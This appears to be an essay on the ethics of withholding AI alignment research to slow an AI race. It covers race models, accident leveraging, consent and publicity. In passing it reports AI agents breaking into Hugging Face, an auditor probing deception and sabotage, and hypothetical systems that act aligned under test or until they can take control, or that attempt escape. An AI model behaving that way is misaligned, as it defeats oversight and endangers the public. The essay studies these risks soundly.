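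These time spans come from Gan's assumptions, not from data on how fast alignment research moves. The assumption that a given share of computing power yields the same safety knowledge, however large the total has become, probably makes catching up look too slow. Automated researchers might also catch up quickly on problems where results are easy to score. But some researchers who moved to other fields during the pause would not return when racing resumed.

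Rinehart's (2026) opinion piece *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* gives another reason to continue alignment research. Rinehart borrows from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky the idea that people have to search for safety, because they often learn which measures worked only after trying them. Stopping the search because the next step might be dangerous gives up the knowledge needed to manage the danger. He thinks competition between companies has so far encouraged this search. As evidence, he cites results from Petri, an automated auditor that puts models through realistic scenarios designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI got markedly better results during 2025, even as they became more capable.

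Rinehart published this in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An improving score on simulated scenarios evidently didn't rule out serious misbehaviour, and he had written that the trend might not continue. But a policy of holding back alignment research could easily restrict work like the auditor by mistake, since the auditor's results can alarm developers as well as reassure them.

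Slowing the wrong activity could make a restart even worse. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, consider a ban on deploying AI that leaves companies free to develop it. Investors could wait for the ban to end while the unreleased systems became more powerful and more tempting to use. When it ended, society would have to adapt to those systems all at once, without having tried weaker ones. They would prefer to freeze the most advanced capabilities while alignment research continues, though they worry that a public angry about AI might stop that research too.

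### The least worried developer

Fear restrains cautious people most, but the outcome of the race may not depend on them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions count in the end, because the other teams never finish.

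Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε of risk in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance when

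s = μ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls with a larger μ because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
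|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, so a narrow lead means few precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that news that a rival has already stopped helps others to stop. News that a rival is close behind can have the opposite effect.

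The teams all have the same enmity and all judge the danger correctly, so the model has no careless team. Holding the teams' choices fixed makes it easy to add one. If two teams with capabilities drawn between 0 and 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%. If a scare leads both to choose 0.9, the chance drops to 10%. If it leads only one to do so, that team usually loses, and the chance of disaster is still 43%. With five teams, four at 0.9 and one at 0.5, the careless team wins about 60% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 34%.

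One cautious laboratory also achieves little by itself in Gan's scenario. If it makes a small cut in its capability research, its rivals speed up rather than slow down when the commercial prize is less than three times what each laboratory would be worth without the prize.

The developers most likely to ignore the danger may be those with the least to lose. Fernández Domingos and Han note that people in earlier contest experiments often took bigger risks when they had little chance of winning, or when the winner took most of the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects probably never had a chance of winning. Even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the unilateralist's curse applies to releasing a system as well as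 to publishing a result.

The formula should therefore allow for the possibility that the race continues but the cautious developers no longer lead it. If that raises p2 from 30% to 40%, the limit on q drops from 40% to 29%.

Withholding alignment research does little harm where a careless developer would ignore it anyway, as a supporter of holding back could argue. That is least likely for methods that also make a product work better, because a developer will adopt those for commercial reasons, whatever it thinks about the danger. Research that makes safety cheap could therefore protect the public from a careless developer that fear of an accident wouldn't restrain.

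### Accidents as a route to a ban

So far, fear has worked by making developers hesitate. Some philosophers hope for a more lasting effect, with an accident alarming governments enough to ban further development. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, discusses this hope and describes four ways humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. Scientific obstacles might prevent anyone from building it, or humanity might ban it. If it is built, its goals might give it no reason to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals did give it a reason.

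A ban requires governments to agree that AI is a grave danger and to jointly give up its benefits. The three philosophers think accidents might bring that about. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Governments might have banned AI if the city had been destroyed, but without an accident, nobody sees a reason to halt development. Ten years later, companies release a far more powerful system that the same technology cannot stop, and it destroys humanity.

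They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because it makes a ban less likely. They don't argue that any particular accident should be allowed to happen, since preventing it would certainly avoid the direct harm and may barely change the chance of a ban. But they want people who take bans seriously to prepare to use accidents politically, which they call accident leveraging. Their argument depends on an accident changing policy permanently, unlike the thermostat model, in which each failure prompts a limited response.

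Their own method of estimating risk shows how large the hidden harm would have to be to outweigh the benefit. They multiply the chances that each of the four ways to survive fails. If each chance is 50%, the probability that humanity is destroyed is 6.25%. Suppose alignment research lowers alignment's chance of failing from 50% to 40%. To cancel this gain, it would have to raise the ban's chance of failing from 50% to 62.5%. A breakthrough that ended visible accidents might conceivably do that. An ordinary research project surely wouldn't, but it wouldn't lower alignment's chance of failing by ten points either, so its net effect on the risk depends on how the two changes compare.

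Accidents only sometimes lead people to reject a technology. The three philosophers mention the Hindenburg disaster, which ended travel by airship, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which injured nobody but did much to turn Americans against nuclear power. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before that, mainly because of costs, so the accident doesn't fully explain the move away from nuclear power. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet no country has banned cars. The philosophers expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is serious, an AI system clearly caused it, and a small change to the system could not have prevented it.

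Sterri and Skjelbred object that an accident is unlikely to be both serious enough to make developers and states cautious and small enough to recover from. If a malfunction kills a few people, companies that profit from AI can call it a technical glitch and fix it. If it nearly destroys humanity, it may come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no accident of intermediate size, because a misaligned system might behave well until it was powerful enough to take control. In that case, people who had held back alignment research in the hope of a warning would face a dangerous system without having received one.

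The events of 2026 fit the first of these objections. AI systems clearly caused the summer's breaches, but the breaches killed no one, and developers responded with patches and short pauses.

This argument depends heavily on the chance that an accident is unsurvivable. If the chance of eventual catastrophe is 30% without a ban and 5% with one, an accident that leads to a ban lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, while an unsurvivable accident raises it by 70. The first serious accident therefore has to be at least 2.8 times as likely to lead to a ban as to be unsurvivable, or it raises the overall risk. This calculation leaves out the people who die in accidents that humanity survives.

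In a published reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they support neither causing accidents nor allowing them. By their definition, someone allows an accident if they know they could have prevented it and would ordinarily be expected to help. They want to put more effort into getting effective policy adopted after an accident. People can do that and still do as much alignment research as possible, because accidents may happen anyway. A researcher who withholds a working safety method in the hope of a useful accident comes much closer to allowing one.

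Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about jobs to build support for a ban. They think that rapid automation could unite workers across the world against advanced AI, and that companies would find mass unemployment harder to dismiss as a glitch. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. They can't think of a case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automating an entire field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A ban in Europe might have no effect on the United States or China, which would gain an economic lead by ignoring it. AI also becomes harder to remove as an economy comes to rely on it. Waiting for an accident has the same problem, since AI may be everywhere by the time a sufficiently alarming one occurs.

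Sterri and Skjelbred also raise a practical difficulty. People who have done nothing to prevent an accident will not be very convincing when they use it to demand a ban. They suggest that one part of the AI safety community could let the harm happen while another campaigned against it, but they admit that the plan might be self-defeating if the public found out.

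## Who may decide to leave a danger in place

Sterri and Skjelbred treat the AI safety community almost as one person who picks a strategy and sticks to it. This helps them work out what a strategy could achieve if everyone cooperated. But nobody elected that community, and most of the people an AI accident would harm do not belong to it. Holding back alignment research leaves these people in danger, so even if it lowered the overall risk, whoever decides to do it would need the right to make that choice for them.

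### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but not stop her from falling, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. They think it would be irresponsible to give it to her.

Their argument about AI has the same form:

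1. An AI system will eventually fail disastrously. (They suggest counting only failures directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

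It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present this as a puzzle, because the conclusion is highly implausible but the premises seem sound. An optimist can reject the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Another reply is to put a net under the climber, which for AI would mean limiting the damage a failing system can do. Others point to what people would learn from the first failure, or to the good AI might do before it happens. The three philosophers find serious problems with all these replies. For example, every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and reliability becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection.

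The fourth premise, called "common decency", is only about outcomes. They concede that some moral philosophers reject it as a general rule, because you may have promised to do the act in question, but they think rejecting the argument on those grounds would be a bit desperate.

The climbing example makes the premise look safer than it is. You refuse the climber chalk for her own sake, and she knows you have refused, so she can argue with you or climb down. But when a laboratory hides an alignment method to keep its rivals cautious, the people who might be hurt never learn that anything was withheld from them.

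### Five possible deciders

A researcher, funder, company, government or group of states could hold back alignment research, but none of them could limit the danger to people who had agreed to it.

| Decider | Authority | Who bears the risk without a say | Who can hold it to account | Can it reverse the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher choosing a topic | Over her own work | Nearly everyone | Hardly anyone | Yes, but the lost years are gone |
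| Funder | Over its own money | Nearly everyone | Trustees, donors or taxpayers | Yes, if the research teams still exist |
| Company withholding results | Over its own secrets | Everyone but its owners and managers | Directors, shareholders, sometimes courts | It can publish at any time |
| National government | Over people and firms on its territory | Foreigners, and citizens who cannot vote | Voters, courts and the press, in a democracy | Yes, by a new decision |
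| States acting by treaty | Whatever the members grant | People in other states or under unelected rulers | Other members and inspectors | Yes, by amendment or withdrawal |

No decider can reverse an accident that happens in the meantime.

An individual researcher has the clearest authority to leave a danger in place, because she decides only about her own work. Funders have more power than they seem to. If a foundation supports most of the people working on a problem, its refusal can end the work, and applicants may never learn whether the foundation thought their project was weak or feared it would succeed.

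A company's motives are especially hard to check. An alignment method may also be a valuable trade secret, so managers who say they are hiding it to keep rivals careful could be protecting profits instead. Directors answer to shareholders, who gain if the company stays ahead.

Governments have taken risks on behalf of the whole world before. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their colleagues concluded that this was very unlikely but were not certain. The project went ahead, and hardly anyone outside it knew about the possible danger.

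A treaty can give more of the people at risk some representation. But only two governments signed the ABM Treaty, even though a nuclear war would also have killed people in allied and neighbouring countries.

### Consent

Taken literally, most people's view that you shouldn't endanger others without asking them would forbid almost everything. If people could veto every risk to themselves, neighbours could stop each other from driving.

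Counting expected deaths avoids this problem but ignores fairness. Suppose you must expose either one person to a 90% chance of death or a hundred people to a 1% chance each. On average, the first option kills 0.9 people and the second kills one, so a rule that counts only expected deaths requires you to put the 90% risk on one person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives this example and outlines a compromise that draws on the work of Sven Ove Hansson. Under this compromise, each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but they may override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for instance, endanger one another, and in exchange they all get to drive.

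Someone who holds back alignment research can claim that the public gets a slower race in exchange. In the first break-even example, holding back lowers accident risk if the race has only a 20% chance of continuing anyway, so each person exposed to the policy is safer. The philosopher Johann Frick defends a related view, that we should judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person in advance, and the policy might pass that test on these figures. But if the chance is 60%, holding back raises accident risk. Whether the public benefits therefore depends on how rivals will behave, and the person guessing at that is the same one who wants to hold back the research.

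The people who benefit may also differ from those put at risk. Suppose a laboratory hides a method that would make medical AI more reliable, and this does slow the race. Everybody becomes slightly safer, but hospital patients bear an extra risk that nobody asked them to accept.

A strong reply from defenders is that companies that race don't ask anyone's permission either. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he may jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. By contrast, Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked very few people, if any, for permission to risk their lives.

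This is a good answer to a company that complains about researchers withholding their work, but not to the public. If a taxi driver speeds without asking his passengers, that doesn't give a mechanic the right to leave the brakes unrepaired in the hope of frightening him into slowing down.

A researcher who publishes a method that brings deployment forward also changes the danger for people who never agreed to it, so the consent test does not automatically favour openness. One advantage of withholding is that she can still publish later, whereas she can't take back a published method. But publishing lets other people respond. Regulators can ask whether companies are now deploying too fast, and critics can test whether the method works.

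Häggström agrees that individual vetoes are unworkable. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that nothing like this existed.

Even voters who accepted a risk would need to know what they had accepted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate up to a 2% chance of human extinction to gain the benefits of AI, partly because AI might save people from other disasters. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to every new model. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Decisions to withhold safety research can add up in the same way. A hundred researchers and companies might each hide something that seems unimportant, and nobody would be in a position to limit the total.

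### Publicity

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains one of his examples, in which a large state plans to annex a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this principle, the small states would unite to stop it. Kant took that as a sign that the principle was unjust.

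While the alignment problem is really unsolved, a legislature can delay research openly, and the announcement may make rivals more afraid. A laboratory that already has a solution and hides it to keep others afraid has to do so secretly. If it announced what it was doing, others would learn that the problem could be solved, lose some of their fear, and try to get the method. Its plan depends on other people believing something false about the danger they face.

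But many innocent plans also fail if somebody announces them. If police published the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave before it. The police could still publish the general principle that they may keep the dates of raids secret. A laboratory might likewise defend the principle that researchers should finish a method before releasing it, without mentioning that it wants to keep rivals afraid. Kant gave no rule for how general a principle must be when we test it.

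The philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only when the people who would defeat it have at least partly good moral reasons. Gangsters who would escape a raid if it were announced have no such reasons. People who demand a working safety method to protect themselves from an accident have a very good reason, although a company that wants the method so that it can race has a worse one.

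Passing Kant's test doesn't show that a policy is right, because he meant the test only to detect wrongs. An actor can announce almost anything if nobody is powerful enough to stop it. Kant himself allowed that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death. A company far ahead of its rivals might be equally hard to stop if it announced that it was withholding a safety method.

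Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, offers the best defence of those who keep secrets. He thought it could be right to do something secretly that would be wrong to do openly, and that this doctrine should stay fairly secret too. He compared lying with celibacy. He argued that both would be disastrous if everyone practised them, but society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. If it openly permitted lying whenever a lie seemed useful, people would lose their aversion to lying.

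Hiding safety results is more like lying in this respect. If researchers accepted it as a public service, any company that wanted to withhold a result for commercial reasons could use the same excuse. On Sidgwick's view, a researcher might therefore hide a result on rare occasions and still teach everyone else to publish.

Bernard Williams called this kind of thinking "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends it, arguing that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong in the open. Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach and use to justify their behaviour to others.

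Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right in principle, acting on their view is risky in alignment research. Nobody can correct someone who decides in secret, and it is extremely hard to judge how hiding one result would affect a worldwide AI race.

John Rawls thought we should prefer principles of justice that can serve as public rules. Such rules must still work when everyone knows them, be clear enough to follow, and let people check whether others on the whole comply. "Publish safety research unless it would make developers careless" is a poor public rule, because sensible people will disagree about what makes developers careless and nobody can inspect a paper that was never written.

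G. A. Cohen objected that some principles are good even though no one can check whether people follow them. A couple can believe in sharing housework fairly without being able to measure how bad the husband's back is, and each can then ask only for honest effort from the other. That standard seems right for a researcher deciding what to study but wrong for rival companies, which have good reason to doubt one another's honesty.

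### Doing and allowing

Nobody has a duty to take on a particular research project. A computer scientist who studies whale song instead of deceptive AI wrongs no one, even if her work on AI would have led to an important discovery. Cappelen and colleagues point out that, in a sense, everyone allows every accident, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. Their definition of allowing therefore requires both knowledge and an ordinary expectation of help.

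The researcher who changes topic meets neither condition. She can't know that her project would have worked, and nobody expects her in particular to do it. A laboratory with a tested method comes much closer to meeting the first condition, but it's less clear whether it meets the second. A developer has to protect its own customers, but people don't usually expect it to fix its rivals' products. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt from 1959 onwards, and people still praise its generosity, which suggests they don't think Volvo had a duty to share. The case for such a duty is stronger with powerful AI, because a rival's accident could kill people who had never bought anything from either company.

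Removing protection is worse than failing to provide it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discussed a case in which someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If an enemy drags the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to save two other people instead, he lets the jumper die.

A laboratory that keeps a new alignment method secret is, in effect, withholding help. It would come much closer to causing the harm if it removed the method from systems that people already relied on. It would also be doing more than withholding help if it paid a university team not to publish the same discovery. A similar distinction applies to governments. A legislature that postpones its own alignment programme withholds help, but one that forbids everyone else's alignment research stops people who were ready to help. A moratorium therefore needs a much stronger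 justification than a budget cut.

The distinction can't settle everything, because it concerns how someone behaves, not how much danger results. If ten researchers who understand a problem all quietly stop working on it, the public may lose more than it would from one hidden paper. Their reasons matter too. A doctor may change speciality because she prefers treating children, or because she hopes that deaths on her old ward will embarrass the hospital. The ward loses a doctor either way, but she wants patients to suffer only in the second case.

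### People as a warning

The rules for medical experiments limit what researchers may do to a few people for the sake of many. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* traces these limits to the Kantian idea that nobody should treat a person merely as a means.

The doctrine of double effect sometimes permits a harm that we foresee as a side effect, but forbids intending harm as a means to an end. *Risk, Double Effect, and the Social Benefit Requirement* applies a related principle to risk. It argues that it is wrong to intend that someone face a serious risk as a means to an end, even if the person is never harmed, and that payment and informed consent don't always make it right.

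A plan to leave AI systems unsafe until a disaster persuades governments to ban them fails this test, because it works only if people are harmed and others see it. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to greatly raise the risk of serious accidents to rally support for a ban that might never come or might turn out to be unnecessary. They consider this strategy closer to terrorism than their own plan to use anger about lost jobs. They see the same dilemma in older movements, such as whether socialists should oppose reforms that would help workers but also calm them down. Unlike workers who refuse a small concession, however, people killed in an AI accident would suffer from a decision they didn't make.

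The test is less clear about using fear to slow AI development, because that plan succeeds best if nobody is ever hurt. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms slow down because a disaster would end their own profits. Such a firm would be just as cautious if the disaster could harm nobody else, so the danger to the public is a side effect of the plan and not the means by which it works. But a government may slow down because it fears for its citizens. The plan then works by leaving those citizens in danger, and someone who holds back research to influence that government is using them.

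A milder plan avoids victims by relying on near accidents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want campaigners to be ready to use these as well as accidents. An AI's escape attempt that engineers stop in time can serve as a warning, and it can happen without anyone withholding a safety measure.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a researcher is developing a way to detect deception in AI systems. She begins to fear that it will mostly help companies deploy sooner, so she switches to working on treaty verification. She tells her colleagues why and gives her notes to anyone who wants to continue.

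Suppose a company discovers a training method that reliably keeps its models from going beyond their instructions. It tests the method thoroughly and uses it in its own products, but tells nobody because its managers hope that rivals will stay afraid and slow down.

In the third case, an elected legislature holds open hearings and then postpones a publicly funded alignment programme for two years. It hopes other countries will be more willing to negotiate limits on AI while alignment remains unsolved. Private research continues, and the delay ends automatically unless legislators vote to extend it.

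| Test | Researcher changes topic | Company hides a method | Legislature delays a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody agreed, but she takes nothing from them | Fails | Voters have a say, foreigners do not |
| Publicity | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Doing and allowing | Barely even allows harm | Knowingly allows harm | Allows harm despite a duty to protect |
| Use of persons | Passes unless she wants an accident | Depends on whose danger is meant to frighten rivals | Uses the public's danger to press other governments |

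The tests give largely the same results for the first two cases. The researcher has a right to change her work, she hides nothing, and her plan does not depend on anyone being hurt. The company knows it could make other people safer, but it deceives them about the danger and withholds the protection that its own products use.

The company's best defence is that keeping the secret might slow the race enough that fewer people would die, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer could accept as a justification. However, the managers would have to judge correctly that the secret would not leak, that rivals would react with caution, and that commercial interest had not shaped their reasoning. The public would have no way to find out if the managers were wrong about any of these.

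The legislature passes some of the tests and does worse on others. It has the best claim to decide for its citizens, and it does so openly. But its job is to protect them, so it has less excuse than the researcher for leaving them in danger. If it hopes their danger will push foreign governments to negotiate, it also uses them as a means to that end, even if a majority voted for it. People abroad face the same risk without having had a vote.

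The same law can pass or fail Kant's publicity test depending on the legislature's reasons for it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that people who want to use accidents politically may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, because licensing prevents more accidents. A legislature can tell voters that it chose liability because licences are slow and expensive, but it could hardly tell them that it wanted some accidents to happen.

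Those with the strongest case for deciding alone tend to have the least effect. A researcher is free to change topic, but someone else will often do the work. A company with a method nobody else has found could affect the whole race, but it has the weakest case for deciding alone. If several companies find the method, the unilateralist's curse applies to them too.

### Whether a public body could decide

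A legislature or regulator has a better claim than a company to decide whether to leave a danger in place, provided it knows what it is choosing and can carry out the choice.

A public body would have serious difficulty judging the danger it was leaving in place. It would have to rely largely on tests of AI systems, and Häggström gives two reasons to distrust these. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet in use, and a capable enough system might behave well only because it recognises the test. Testers would then have to trust the system before they could trust the test results. Alignment research is partly meant to solve this problem, so a body that stopped all of it would know less about the danger.

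Some of the evidence would also have to stay confidential. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends that people who write constitutions hold some discussions in closed committees, to encourage serious argument, and others in open session, to expose bad deals. An AI regulator could similarly have its experts examine unpublished methods in private, then publish its decision, the reasons for it and the date it would end. Private discussion might also improve the advice, since there is evidence that experts who worry about their careers are less willing to disagree in public.

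No existing body seems to have enough reach to slow alignment research worldwide. A national parliament can postpone its own programmes and perhaps restrict research on its territory, but companies and researchers abroad would continue. States could go further by treaty, but their inspectors would still have to distinguish alignment research from ordinary product development.

### Open limits on capabilities

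States that want a slower race could limit how powerful AI systems may become while letting alignment research continue. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for tools that could help enforce such limits.

Limits of this kind do better on all four tests. They don't require anyone to stay in danger as a warning or to suppress a remedy, and governments can announce them without defeating their purpose. They come closer to Rawls's idea of a public rule, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres but can't observe that research was left undone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that large AI models need specialised chips that are scarce and extremely hard to make, which gives governments something to monitor.

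Deciding what to ban is harder. The three philosophers consider banning anything more powerful than today's systems, all machine learning, or even all artificial computation. The first ban would do the least damage, but officials would struggle to say exactly which systems it covered. The stricter bans would be clearer but would destroy an enormous amount of useful technology. Limits also burden people who haven't consented to them. Someone with an incurable disease might reasonably want faster progress and accept more risk for it, as Aaronson would. But she would know about the limit and could campaign against it.

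Defenders of holding back can answer that no such limit exists, that governments may take years to agree on one, and that a researcher or company can act today. This is their best practical argument, though it would be stronger if acting alone worked better. It supports a researcher who leaves a project she believes is doing harm, but government delay doesn't give a company the right to hide a remedy from the public.

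Open limits would not be fair to everyone either. If the United States and China agreed on one, people in India or Nigeria might have to live with it without any part in the decision.
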